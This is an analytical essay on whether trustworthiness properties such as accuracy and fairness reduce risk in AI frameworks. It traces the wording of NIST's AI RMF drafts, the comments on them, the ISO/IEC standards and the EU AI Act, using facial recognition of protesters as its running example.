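# The relationship between trustworthiness and risk in AI risk management frameworks

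## What frameworks mean by trustworthiness and by risk

An AI risk management framework is guidance for finding, assessing and reducing the harm that an organisation's AI systems may do. Most frameworks list properties that a trustworthy system should have, such as accuracy, interpretability and fairness, and their drafters usually assume that a system with more of these properties carries less risk. That assumption is hard to test, partly because drafters disagree on what "trustworthy" and "risk" mean.

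In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of the dissident Konstantin Kotov, who faced prison for peaceful protests. According to his account in the European Court of Human Rights' *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), police found pictures of the protest on a public Telegram channel, identified him by face recognition, and several days later used live cameras to locate and arrest him. Privacy International's *ECtHR rules Russian use of facial recognition illegal* reports that he was fined 20,000 rubles (about €200) for failing to notify the authorities of his demonstration. The Court unanimously found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression, according to its press release, *Use of facial-recognition technology breached rights of Moscow underground protestor* (2023). The Court warned that such use of the technology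 could have a "chilling effect" on other people's willingness to speak and assemble.

The system worked correctly here and found the man the police wanted. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (2022) reported that test data from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) placed two suppliers of Moscow's surveillance system, NtechLab and VisionLabs, second and third in the world for the quality of their algorithms. A test ranking of algorithms is weaker evidence of accuracy than a measurement of cameras in a station. But if the system was accurate, and the operator had also tested it for bias and documented it thoroughly, would it be low-risk?

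Better matching clearly would not help a protester, and it might make things worse. *Stalker state*, by the Russian rights group OVD-Info, describes 141 of the detentions involving face recognition as "preventive". *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, calls the technology too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not". Mistaken matches also do harm, such as the wrongful arrests described in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026). Yet the same ability to find a face in a crowd has uses that many people would welcome. A six-month pilot in Croydon, in south London, produced 173 arrests, one of which led to a prison sentence for a registered sex offender, according to *London police to expand live facial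 recognition use* (SC Media, 2026). How the operator uses a correct match seems to matter at least as much as whether the match is correct.

### Frameworks, standards and laws

The main US framework is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), known as the AI RMF. NIST, an agency of the Department of Commerce, wrote it for organisations of any size and in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. A hospital considering buying a diagnostic tool could use the framework to decide who is responsible for the tool, what might go wrong, how to test for that and what to do about the results. These steps roughly match the four functions in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which are govern, map, measure and manage. NIST says the actions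 under these functions are not a checklist. NIST is revising the framework, and a White House plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

The AI RMF is voluntary, so an organisation that ignores it breaks no rule. Technical standards are more formal. National standards bodies negotiate them through committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and they set out definitions, guidance or requirements. Standards are also voluntary in themselves, but a customer can write one into a contract and a legislature can refer to one in a statute. A law binds everyone within its scope, and a regulator can punish breaches. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) sets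 examples of all three side by side: the AI RMF, the standards ISO/IEC 42001 (on managing AI within an organisation) and ISO/IEC 23894 (on AI risk), and the obligations in the European Union's AI Act. Confusing trustworthiness with low risk in voluntary guidance may only mislead a reader, but in a law it could exempt a dangerous but well-documented system from duties that should apply to it.

### Harm, hazard and the arithmetic of risk

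Much of the vocabulary of risk comes from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), also called Guide 51, is a manual for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Glukhin's arrest would not count as harm under this definition, since it injured nobody's health and damaged no property. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) uses a broader sense of harm that covers negative impacts on individuals, groups, organisations, society and the environment, and it explicitly mentions threats to civil liberties. AI frameworks need this broader sense because AI systems often cause harm through decisions about people.

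Severity is how bad a harm is. Likelihood is the chance that the harm happens, which in Guide 51 depends on people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Exposure matters especially with AI because an operator can increase it enormously without changing the system. SC Media reported that over 470,000 people passed the cameras in the Croydon pilot. If one passer-by in 100,000 set off a false alert (an invented rate), the police could expect about five false alerts. With ten times as many people, they could expect about 47.

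ISO/IEC define risk as a "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity, without a formula. The usual way to combine them is to multiply the two for each possible harmful event and add up the results:

R = Σ pᵢ × sᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of event i over some period, and sᵢ is its severity on a common scale. The table applies this, using invented numbers, to an imaginary city that runs a face recognition network for a year.

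| Event | Probability | Severity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police detain someone whom the system misidentified | 0.20 | 50 | 10 |
| An intruder steals the stored face images | 0.05 | 200 | 10 |
| Police detain a correctly identified peaceful protester | 0.50 | 60 | 30 |
| Total risk | | | 50 |

If the city buys a more accurate algorithm, the chance of a mistaken detention halves to 0.10, which lowers the total by 5 points. But the police also find protesters more easily, so the probability in the third row rises to 0.60, which adds 6 points. The total goes from 50 to 51, making the more accurate system slightly riskier. With other numbers it would be safer, so the formula alone doesn't determine whether greater accuracy raises or lowers risk.

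A control is a measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm. Suppose that, with the original algorithm, a judge must approve every search of protest footage, which cuts the third probability from 0.50 to 0.10 and the total from 50 to 26. The inherent risk, before any safeguard, is 50, and the residual risk, which remains afterwards, is 26. The definition in NIST's glossary entry *Inherent Risk*, taken from a guide to corporate risk management, is narrower in that it refers to risk "to an entity", meaning the organisation itself, which does not include protesters.

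The sum has weaknesses. A catastrophe with a severity of 10,000 and a probability of one in a thousand contributes 10 points, the same as the mistaken detention, though many people would want to guard against the catastrophe first. Assigning a severity of 60 to a night in a police cell and 200 to a stolen database is also a value judgement. The inputs are often guesses, and NIST acknowledges a lack of consensus on robust, verifiable ways to measure both risk and trustworthiness.

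### Risk that can be positive

General management mostly uses a different definition. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the standard known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from what the organisation expects, whether positive, negative or both. A project therefore carries risk if it may beat its forecast, not only if it may fail. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* that US federal agencies use the same wording.

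The difficulty is whose objectives count. ISO wrote the standard for organisations managing the risks they face. The Moscow police were uncertain whether the cameras would find Glukhin, and for them finding him was the good outcome. They would consider his loss only if respecting his rights were one of their objectives, or if they expected the arrest to harm them later, such as through a judgment in Strasbourg. ISO defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a decision or be affected by it, which would include Glukhin, but an organisation can recognise him as a stakeholder without making his welfare one of its objectives.

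NIST drew on both traditions for the AI RMF, which defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, good or bad. When the consequences are bad, risk is a function of the likelihood and magnitude of harm. Only this narrower definition is of much use for asking whether trustworthiness lowers risk. Under the full ISO definition, a more capable system could carry more "risk" simply because it might do more good than expected.

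### Trust and trustworthiness

ISO/IEC's vocabulary *Trustworthiness* (TS 5723, 2022) defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". "Verifiable" means that somebody can measure the ability or demonstrate it with objective evidence, so a vendor's assurance is not enough. The characteristics that need checking depend on the context and the product, and examples include accuracy, reliability, privacy, security, transparency and safety.

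Trust, unlike trustworthiness, is an attitude of the person who relies on a system, and it can be misplaced. People trust systems that do not deserve it and distrust systems that do. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and notes that scholars use "trustworthiness" for both an objective attribute of a system and an observer's perception of that attribute. Only the attribute fits the ISO/IEC definition. The distinction between trust and trustworthiness matters for risk because people who trust a system tend to use it more and check it less, which raises exposure and lets more errors through. NIST expects greater trustworthiness to cultivate public trust, but that trust is beneficial only if it matches what the system can do.

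The ISO/IEC definition also leaves open whose interests count. The Moscow system may be highly trustworthy if only the police's expectations matter, but it fails if Glukhin's matter too, because he presumably did not expect the state to track him for carrying a cardboard figure. Mehrotra and colleagues call trustworthiness a contested concept "shaped by those with the power to define it". Including more stakeholders captures more of the possible harm but makes trustworthiness less distinct from a judgement about risk, and the definition does not resolve this trade-off.

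### The seven properties in the AI RMF

NIST lists seven trustworthiness "characteristics", several of them pairs. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) explains them roughly as follows.

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence confirms that the system fulfils the requirements of its intended use, and it performs without failure for a given time under given conditions. Accuracy and robustness belong here. |
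| Safe | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. |
| Secure and resilient | Protections prevent unauthorised access and use, and the system can withstand or recover from attacks and unexpected events. |
| Accountable and transparent | People who interact with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and someone answers for the outcomes. |
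| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reached an output (explainability) and what the output means for its purpose (interpretability). |
| Privacy-enhanced | The design helps to protect autonomy, identity and dignity, for example through freedom from intrusion and limits on observation. |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The organisation addresses discrimination and harmful bias, whether it comes from institutions, from data and algorithms, or from human judgement. |

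The second row defines "safe" by the absence of danger, so making a system safer in this sense already reduces a risk. Guide 51 is more explicit and defines safety as freedom from risk that is "not tolerable". Finding that safe systems do less harm therefore shows very little, and a real test has to look at properties whose definitions don't mention harm, such as accuracy or explainability. The second row's definition covers danger to life, health, property and the environment but not to liberty, so the cameras that led to Glukhin's arrest could count as safe. ISO/IEC advise drafters to avoid the adjective where they can, because readers may take it as an assurance of freedom from risk, and suggest "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

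A defender of the AI RMF could reasonably reply that accuracy, bias testing and documentation cover only part of the list, and that the Moscow network would surely fail on privacy because it tracks protesters. Strength elsewhere would not make up for that failure, since NIST holds that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". This reply works against anyone who declares a system trustworthy after checking only three items. It does little to support the general assumption, though, because judging the network on privacy already means examining what it does to people. NIST itself claims only that approaches that enhance trustworthiness "can reduce" negative risks.

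### Two questions

People tend to confuse two questions about trustworthiness and risk. The first is empirical, and asks whether systems with more of these properties do less harm. The second is whether a framework should record trustworthiness and risk separately or treat one as a guide to the other. NIST put both concepts under one heading, "AI Risks and Trustworthiness", in its initial draft of the AI RMF, and kept that heading in version 1.0. But organisations already have a separate place to record risk, the risk register, which Quinn and colleagues describe as a running list that documents the likelihood and impact of each threat. The design question is whether the properties need their own record alongside the register.

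A "yes" to the empirical question would not settle the design question. Suppose that every improvement in a face recognition model reduces harm wherever the model is used. On the earlier scale, the same model might carry a risk of 2 in a phone lock and 50 in a camera network over a protest route. An improvement that halves both risks leaves the network at 25, still far above the phone lock's original 2. A buyer who saw only the model's trustworthiness rating would miss this difference. NIST insists that the properties depend on context, which is a reason to rate the phone lock and the network separately. But ratings that took full account of how many people each use affects, and how badly, would be risk ratings even if they were called trustworthiness ratings.

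Finding that explanations never prevent harm would also not settle whether to keep one record or two. Drafters could still record explainability separately, on the ground that people are owed reasons for decisions about them. Or they could remove it from the list and keep a single record of only the properties that reduce harm.

The layout of a framework also cannot show whether trustworthiness and risk are correlated in practice. A framework might list them separately even if they are correlated, just as doctors record height and weight separately even though taller people tend to be heavier. Determining whether they are correlated requires measuring the harm.

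## The draft NIST framework's claim that trustworthiness and risk are inversely related

NIST published a concept paper for its AI Risk Management Framework in December 2021 and released an initial draft for public comment on 17 March 2022. On page 8 of the draft, NIST wrote that "AI trustworthiness and risk are inversely related". It concluded that approaches to enhancing trustworthiness "can contribute to a reduction or attenuation of related risks".

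The premise that trustworthiness and risk are inversely related is much stronger than the conclusion, which requires only that trustworthiness sometimes helps. An inverse relationship means that one falls whenever the other rises, so a single system that became both more trustworthy and more dangerous would disprove the premise but not the conclusion. NIST gave no evidence for the premise, but it seems to be why NIST organised the draft's AI risks by the properties of trustworthy systems.

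### Three classes of properties

NIST divided twelve attributes into three classes.

| Class | Attributes | How NIST expected organisations to assess them |
|---|---|---|
| Technical characteristics | Accuracy, reliability, robustness, resilience (or machine-learning security) | Designers and developers control these directly and may apply standard measures, such as error rates |
| Socio-technical characteristics | Explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety, managing bias | People have to choose the metrics and thresholds, because no automated process can yet measure these attributes |
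| Guiding principles | Fairness, accountability, transparency | These reflect the norms and laws of particular societies, and no objective standard exists for them |

The inverse claim covered all twelve, although NIST described their links to risk in different ways. It called safety "highly correlated with risk", which is true almost by definition. It wrote that the accuracy threshold corresponding to acceptable risk is "highly context-dependent". It also described risks that explanations can create. For example, an explanation may misrepresent how the model works, or a person may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Adding explanations to a system could therefore add a risk as well as remove one.

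NIST also warned against judging a system by one strength. It listed several kinds of undesirable system, such as a highly secure but unfair one and an accurate but opaque one. Each lacks at least one of the trustworthiness properties. Testing the inverse claim would require a system that has all of them and still does harm, and the list includes no such system.

NIST came close to describing such a case in its discussion of fairness. A system satisfies demographic parity, a common fairness measure, when it gives a particular result to each demographic group at the same rate. NIST conceded that even when a system meets this and other fairness measures, "sometimes the harm of a system is in its existence". A camera network that tracks protesters of every ethnicity at the same rate would be one example.

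This concession doesn't strictly contradict the inverse claim. NIST made it while arguing that fairness is more than a set of technical measures, so NIST could say that the camera network is unfair, and therefore untrustworthy, however well it scores on those measures. But then an assessor must decide whether the network should exist before rating its fairness, so the rating would depend on a judgement about harm and could not be used to predict it.

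### Accurate systems in unjust uses

In *Comment on AI RMF Initial Draft*, an anonymous commenter challenged the claim that trustworthiness and risk are inversely related. The commenter imagined a company whose system passes its thresholds for accuracy, interpretability and so on, but whose customer uses it in a harmful and unjust way, for example in law enforcement. The commenter argued that improving the system's accuracy or managing its technical bias would not reduce the risk to the people it is used on, and could even increase that risk "by supporting an unjust or oppressive system".

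The commenter's objection to the general claim is right but slightly overstated. A more accurate face recognition system should lead to fewer mistaken arrests, so some risks to the public fall, as in the earlier example of the imaginary city. Accuracy reduces the harm from a system's mistakes, but it can increase the harm from the system doing what its operator wants.

NIST had a possible answer on the draft's first page, where it wrote that ensuring a system's inferences are helpful and not harmful in particular uses is "fundamental to trustworthy AI." By that standard, an oppressive police system isn't trustworthy, however accurate it is. The commenter anticipated this answer and objected that the framework didn't seem to discuss how to determine whether a use is harmful.

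That reply is only partly fair. In the draft's Map function, which covers the context in which an organisation will use a system, NIST told organisations to identify potential harms to individuals and society, and to estimate the likelihood of each from sources such as past uses and public incident reports. They also had to check that benefits outweighed risks, ideally with help from an independent third party. But the Bipartisan Policy Center (2022), a Washington think tank, noted in its comments that the draft had no criteria for when a risk is too harmful to an individual or to society. NIST had left those thresholds to system owners, industries, communities and regulators. A police force that considered protest a threat could therefore follow every step and still approve the cameras.

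### Communication and inherent risk

Chris McClean of Avanade, an IT consultancy, annotated a copy of the initial draft, which NIST published with the other comments. McClean wrote that the inverse relationship "isn't quite right". McClean accepted that an organisation can build trust by reducing risk, for example by adding backups and security controls, but noted that it can also increase trust "by simply communicating better".

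This argument does not fully answer NIST, because it is about trust and NIST's sentence was about trustworthiness. But the argument can be repaired. The ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness requires verifiability, and NIST lists transparency as one of the properties of trustworthiness. Suppose a carmaker publishes thorough test results for a driving system it has already sold. Buyers can now verify the system's performance, so it is more trustworthy under both documents, although the cars on the road are no less likely to crash.

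McClean describes this as a difference between "ontological" and "epistemological" risk, meaning roughly the risk that exists and the risk as somebody understands it. In an invented example, the true chance of a serious crash is 1 in 10,000 trips, but a cautious buyer with no information assumes it is 1 in 1,000. After the buyer reads the test results, their estimate falls to 1 in 10,000, while the true chance stays the same. If the buyer had started out too optimistic, greater transparency would have raised the estimate.

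Communication can still lower the real risk if people act on it. A driver who learns that the system performs badly in heavy rain may take the wheel when it rains. Whether transparency reduces harm depends on who receives the information and what they can do with it. A pedestrian hit by the car probably never saw the manual. McClean made a related point about NIST's description of transparency, which referred to the "operators" and "consumers" of AI systems. Many people affected by these systems, such as pedestrians and the targets of face recognition, are neither operators nor consumers.

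The same note contains a separate argument that trust and risk "must be directly proportional" because systems with greater inherent risk, such as driverless vehicles, should have to be more trustworthy. Both claims could be true, because this argument is about how much trustworthiness a system needs, and NIST's claim was about what happens when a system has more of it.

### Properties, outcomes and controls

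McClean also doubted whether NIST's properties were the right categories for sorting risks. According to the notes on the initial draft, privacy is an outcome rather than a characteristic, since people expect a system to respect their privacy, not to be private itself. In the draft, NIST asked organisations to understand the potential impacts of a system's "characteristics", but McClean could not see how a team would identify the impact of a characteristic. It might be easier to describe what would happen if the system lacked one, for example if a breach exposed sensitive data.

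A low score on a property is not necessarily a risk either. McClean gives the example of a system whose explanations make sense to only half of its potential users, because the other half speak a different language. The company will miss its adoption target, but that is a failure to meet a design specification.

McClean offered a clearer alternative in notes on the August 2022 second draft, which NIST also published. Categories of risk make most sense when phrased as "risk to X", such as a risk to human safety, personal privacy or employees' autonomy. Transparency, security and resilience would then be controls that mitigate those risks.

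This would make the empirical question much easier to ask, because a company can investigate whether a particular disclosure reduces privacy breaches more easily than whether transparency reduces "AI risk". Some properties fit the scheme badly, though. Accuracy mostly measures how well a system does its job, and it works as a control only where mistakes cause the harm. And if people are owed transparency for its own sake, as many believe, a company could not justify dropping it just because it didn't prevent harm.

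Keeping a separate record of risk would not solve every problem McClean noted. NIST wanted organisations to include AI risks in enterprise risk management, the process by which a company tracks threats to itself. McClean warned that a company that adds AI risks to its existing register would probably assess only the impact on the company and ignore the impact on people and society. McClean's example was a loan algorithm that rejects people in one postal area more often than people elsewhere with virtually the same finances. McClean regarded this as a known flaw that needs fixing, but "at least not a risk to the enterprise" that handles the applications, though it is presumably a risk to the rejected applicants.

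NIST kept its advice about enterprise risk management in version 1.0, where it also asks organisations to document the likelihood and magnitude of impacts on individuals, communities and society. A company that follows the whole framework should therefore have some record of harm to outsiders, but a company that relies on its existing risk register may not.

### Two meanings of risk

The Bipartisan Policy Center disputed the inverse claim by pointing to the draft's definitions of risk. NIST first defined risk as a measure of how far a potential event negatively influences an entity. In the next paragraph, it noted that, according to ISO, certain risks can be positive. The think tank called these meanings contradictory and argued that if risks can have positive results, the statement that trustworthiness and risk are inversely related "is incorrect".

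If "risk" includes the chance of good outcomes as well as bad ones, it makes little sense to say that a more accurate tool has less risk. Suppose a screening tool finds 90 of every 100 tumours, and an improved version finds 95. The chance of missing a tumour has halved, from 10% to 5%, but the chance of finding one has risen from 90% to 95%. The improved tool therefore has less of one kind of risk and more of the other.

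This objection is also the easiest to answer, since NIST only had to specify that it meant negative risk. That change would not have answered the anonymous commenter, because harm to people in an oppressive police operation is already a negative risk.

### Support for the link

Some commentators outside the formal consultation accepted a connection between trustworthiness and risk. Inside Privacy's *NIST Releases Draft AI Risk Management Framework for Public Comment*, a post on a law firm's blog, repeated the claim of an inverse relationship without objection and concluded that organisations should aspire to build systems with the characteristics of trustworthiness. Sakhaee (2022), in *NIST will cultivate trust in AI by developing a framework for AI*, argued that minimising risks such as discrimination and privacy violations can make systems "better aligned with societal values, hence, more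 trustworthy".

NIST inferred that more trustworthiness can reduce risk, while Sakhaee inferred the reverse, that less risk can produce more trustworthiness. NIST also made this second inference elsewhere in the draft, writing that managing risk and adverse impacts helps to build trustworthy AI. Both inferences may be true, but Sakhaee's is close to true by definition, because a system that violates people's privacy less often is more respectful of privacy. It doesn't follow that making a system more accurate or easier to interpret will reduce privacy violations.

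A better defence of the inverse claim would start with ordinary uses. When a hospital uses software to find tumours, nearly everyone wants the software to succeed and most of the harm comes from its failures, so greater accuracy and reliability should usually reduce harm. The claim is a reasonable rule of thumb in such cases, which may well be the majority. It is unreliable when people disagree about the system's purpose, or when somebody can use a well-functioning system to harm others.

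### How the wording changed

NIST removed the phrase "inversely related" from the second draft, which it released on 18 August 2022. It also replaced the three classes with a single list of seven characteristics. Version 1.0 followed in January 2023.

| Subject | March 2022 | August 2022 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness and risk | "Inversely related" | Enhancing trustworthiness "can also contribute to a reduction of AI risks" | Enhancing trustworthiness "can reduce negative AI risks" |
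| Properties | Twelve, in three classes | Seven, several of them pairs | Seven, several of them pairs |
| Meaning of risk | Negative, with a note that some risks can be positive | Probability and magnitude of consequences, good or bad | Probability and magnitude of consequences, good or bad |
| Limits of fairness measures | Harm may lie in a system's "existence" | Systems with mitigated bias "are not necessarily fair" | As in August, adding that such systems may worsen existing disparities |

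The important change came in August, when NIST stopped asserting a general relationship and kept only the claim that trustworthiness can help. That claim is compatible with the anonymous commenter's example. In January, NIST narrowed the claim to negative risks but made the wording more direct, changing "can also contribute to a reduction" to "can reduce". It also added a warning that neglecting the characteristics can increase the probability and magnitude of negative consequences. That warning is easier to defend than the original claim, because even if inaccurate systems are dangerous, it doesn't follow that accurate ones are safe.

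NIST inserted the word "negative" in many other places. In August it wrote that deploying inaccurate or unreliable systems increases "AI risks", which it changed to "negative AI risks" in January. This resolves the problem that the Bipartisan Policy Center identified, at least in the sentences that NIST edited.

It is unknown whether any particular comment caused these changes. NIST wrote that the second draft "reflects and incorporates the constructive feedback received" and that comments on both drafts informed version 1.0, but it did not attribute the new wording to anyone. The ACLU, a US civil liberties organisation, welcomed the changes that reflected earlier feedback and asked for further improvements. Amazon Web Services, commenting on the second draft, asked NIST to highlight that AI systems can have positive impacts "with proper controls". Version 1.0 contains a sentence about managing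 inequitable outcomes that begins with those words, but NIST does not explain where the sentence came from.

One change arguably weakened the framework. In August, NIST replaced the fairness section's remark about harm from a system's existence with an example of a system whose predictions are roughly balanced across groups but which people with disabilities cannot use. This is a real problem, but it concerns people excluded from using the system, while the earlier remark also covered people who would be better off if the system were not used on them.

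NIST did address such people's situation elsewhere. In the second draft, it added that everyone involved in building and using AI shares responsibility for determining whether the technology is "an appropriate or necessary tool" for the purpose. It also wrote that the decision to deploy a system should rest on an assessment of its trustworthiness characteristics and of "the relative risks, impacts, costs, and benefits". Both passages remain in version 1.0. In the second passage, NIST treats trustworthiness and risk as separate inputs to a decision, which would be odd if measuring one were enough to determine the other.

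### Testing properties and deciding on deployment

The framework's core functions have the same division. Under Measure 2 in version 1.0, an organisation evaluates its system "for trustworthy characteristics", mostly one at a time. It demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable (Measure 2.5), evaluates its security and resilience (2.7), explains the model (2.9) and evaluates fairness and bias (2.11). NIST organised the second draft in much the same way.

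Some of these items are about risk, however. For safety (2.6), NIST requires the organisation to show that the residual negative risk does not exceed its risk tolerance, a condition that was absent from the second draft. For privacy (2.10), the organisation examines "privacy risk" rather than how well the design protects privacy. Measure 2.12 covers the environmental impact of training a model, which isn't one of the seven characteristics. The organisation's results therefore mix descriptions of the system with descriptions of what it might do to the world.

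In the notes on the second draft, McClean asked how anyone should measure whether a model "is explained" and compare that with a measurement of safety risk. A company with a limited budget may have to choose between clearer explanations and a lower accident rate. NIST advises it to prioritise documented risks by impact, likelihood and available resources. The company can estimate the impact and likelihood of an accident, but to do the same for a missing explanation, it must first work out what harm that could lead to.

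The Manage function covers the decision whether to use the system at all. In the initial draft, an organisation had to assess whether AI was "the right tool to solve the given problem". In the second draft, under Manage 1.1, it had to determine whether the system achieved its purpose "and should proceed in development or deployment". In version 1.0, it determines whether the system achieves its intended purposes "and whether its development or deployment should proceed". The added "whether" makes it clearer that a system can achieve its intended purposes and still be one the organisation should not deploy.

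A police force might apply version 1.0 to a camera network and find under Measure that the matches are accurate, the data are secure and the error rates are similar across ethnic groups. It would then conclude, under the first half of Manage 1.1, that the system achieves its purpose. But the force can't decide from these results whether to go ahead. It also needs the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, including the impact on people who want to protest, which it should have recorded under Map 5.1. If it skipped that step or did it badly, it could easily mistake good results under Measure for a reason to proceed.

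Even with a careful record of impacts, the force could decide that the risk is acceptable. NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance in any version. In version 1.0, it writes that development and deployment should stop where a system presents unacceptable levels of negative risk, such as where severe harms are already occurring. In the initial draft, it similarly wrote that in some cases the question is whether to build or deploy the system at all. But the organisation usually decides what is unacceptable, within legal limits.

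NIST's advice on priorities suggests how trustworthiness and risk might be used together. In version 1.0, NIST tells organisations to set clear guidelines for assessing the trustworthiness of each system, and to allocate resources according to the assessed level of risk. A bank might therefore test both its chatbot and its loan model for accuracy and fairness, but spend far more on the loan model because its mistakes do more harm. This requires separate judgements about what the system is like and what is at stake, although NIST never formally distinguishes the two.

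### Starting from risks in the Generative AI Profile

A profile applies the AI RMF to a particular technology, sector or use. In July 2024, NIST published its Generative AI Profile, NIST AI 600-1, for systems that produce text, images and other content. The profile reverses the order of the main framework by starting with twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, then tagging each with the relevant trustworthiness characteristics.

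One of the risks is confabulation, in which a model confidently presents false content as fact. The profile's tags for it include "valid and reliable" and "safe". An organisation using the profile therefore starts with something that could go wrong and then considers which properties relate to it. This is closer to McClean's "risk to X" than the initial draft was, though NIST does not present it as a response to McClean.

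Starting from risks makes it harder to overlook a harm just because it doesn't correspond to a familiar property. Another of the twelve risks is that a model could make it easier to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An organisation that only checked accuracy would treat a correct answer about nerve agents as a good result, while one that started from the risk would be more likely to see that answer as the problem.

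The tags link a property to a risk without showing how strongly, or in which direction, one affects the other. A company might reasonably conclude that better reliability will reduce confabulation, but it would need to test that. The profile is best understood as a change in how NIST organises the subject, and it provides no new evidence that the properties reduce harm.

### The current revision

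NIST planned from the start to update the AI RMF, and promised in version 1.0 to hold a formal review with the AI community no later than 2028. In July 2025, as part of its AI Action Plan, the White House ordered NIST to delete the framework's references to topics such as diversity and climate change. In a March 2026 slide presentation, NIST (2026) listed this revision among its tasks under the plan. In August 2026, the web page for NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) still had a notice that a revised version was in progress.

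The order concerns particular topics, not the relationship between trustworthiness and risk, so the phrase "can reduce negative AI risks" may well survive. But the revision could change which harms an organisation counts. In version 1.0, the third part of the Govern function covers diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that manages AI risks, and NIST describes fairness as including "concerns for equality and equity". If NIST removes such passages, some companies may stop looking for the problems those passages describe. They would then record less risk in their registers, although their systems would affect people as before.

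It is unclear how broadly NIST will interpret the order. Measure 2.12, for instance, mentions environmental impact and sustainability but not climate change, so NIST could keep or delete it.

NIST also released a concept note on 7 April 2026 for another profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure such as electricity and water services, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*, an online guide to AI rules. A concept note is an early proposal, so operators have nothing to apply yet. Critical infrastructure is a difficult case for any framework that relies on trustworthiness ratings, because an error rate that would be a nuisance in a film recommendation service could leave a city without power.

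## How ISO standards and the EU AI Act relate the two

NIST mostly leaves readers to work out how trustworthiness and risk fit together. The ISO/IEC standards on AI and the EU's AI Act are more definite, but they relate the two differently. In the ISO/IEC standards, properties such as fairness are objectives that an organisation may adopt, and risk is uncertainty about achieving them. The AI Act classifies risk by what a system is for, then requires certain properties of every system in a high-risk category.

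### Properties as objectives

ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) is guidance on managing AI risk. It builds on ISO 31000 and keeps that standard's definition of risk. One annex suggests objectives an organisation might hold, including fairness, robustness, privacy, safety, and transparency and explainability. Another lists sources of risk, such as a high level of automation.

A vendor that sells software for scoring job applications might adopt fairness as an objective and set a target that the tool shortlist qualified women and qualified men at rates within 5 percentage points of each other. Anything that makes this outcome uncertain, such as training data from a company that mostly hired men, is then a source of risk. If the vendor collects better data and tests the tool again, it can be more confident of meeting the target, so the risk falls.

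Under this approach, the inverse relationship that NIST dropped from its draft becomes almost true by definition. The more reliably fair the tool is, the lower the risk to the fairness objective. But a low risk to that objective doesn't imply a low risk of harm in general. The tool could meet its target while wrongly rejecting thousands of good candidates of both sexes, and the vendor would have no risk to record if it had no objective concerning those candidates.

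The two annexes also overlap, because one lists transparency as an objective and the other lists a lack of transparency as a source of risk. An opaque scoring model could therefore be a failure in itself, a cause of other failures, or both. A team that doesn't decide how to classify the model may count the same problem twice.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) has similar lists, but it is a standard for management systems, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. Auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard. The certificate covers how the vendor manages its AI, so it doesn't establish that the hiring tool is accurate or that using it is low-risk. A certified vendor could sell both a harmless spelling checker and a tool that decides who gets an interview.

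### Whose objectives count

ISO/IEC 42001 partly corrects the focus on the organisation's own objectives. It requires an organisation assessing its AI risks to consider the consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. The organisation must also carry out an impact assessment covering those individuals and societies, and consider the results in its risk assessment.

ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) explains how to do an impact assessment. The vendor describes the tool, its data, its intended uses and foreseeable misuses, and the people it could affect. It then documents the reasonably foreseeable benefits and harms to those people. The vendor's records therefore include the harm to a qualified applicant who loses an interview because of a bad score, even if the vendor never adopted an objective about applicants like her.

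This partly answers Chris McClean's worry that a company would record only the threats to itself, but it doesn't give the applicant any power. ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, and the vendor normally carries out the assessment and decides what to do about the results. The vendor could find that the tool causes 300 qualified people to miss an interview each year, note that its customers save a great deal of time, and go ahead. The organisation must take the interests of the people affected into account, but it still bases the decision on its own objectives.

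### Sorting by purpose

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, uses the product-safety definition of risk, which excludes "positive" risk. It bans some uses of AI, classes others as high-risk, and places only transparency duties or no duties on most of the rest. General-purpose models have separate rules and a code of practice.

Article 6 can class an AI system as high-risk either because it forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The listed uses are in fields that include biometrics, education, migration and employment. The employment entry covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular to target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. The vendor's tool is therefore high-risk because of its purpose.

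At this stage, the tool's class doesn't depend on how well it works or how many people it scores. A tool that misjudges 1% of applicants is in the same class as one that misjudges 30%, whether it scores fifty people a year or five million. The classification resembles a judgement of inherent risk, except that legislators made it once for a whole category of uses. Under Article 7, the European Commission can add uses to the list, taking into account factors such as the severity of the harm, the number of people affected and whether they can easily reverse the outcome.

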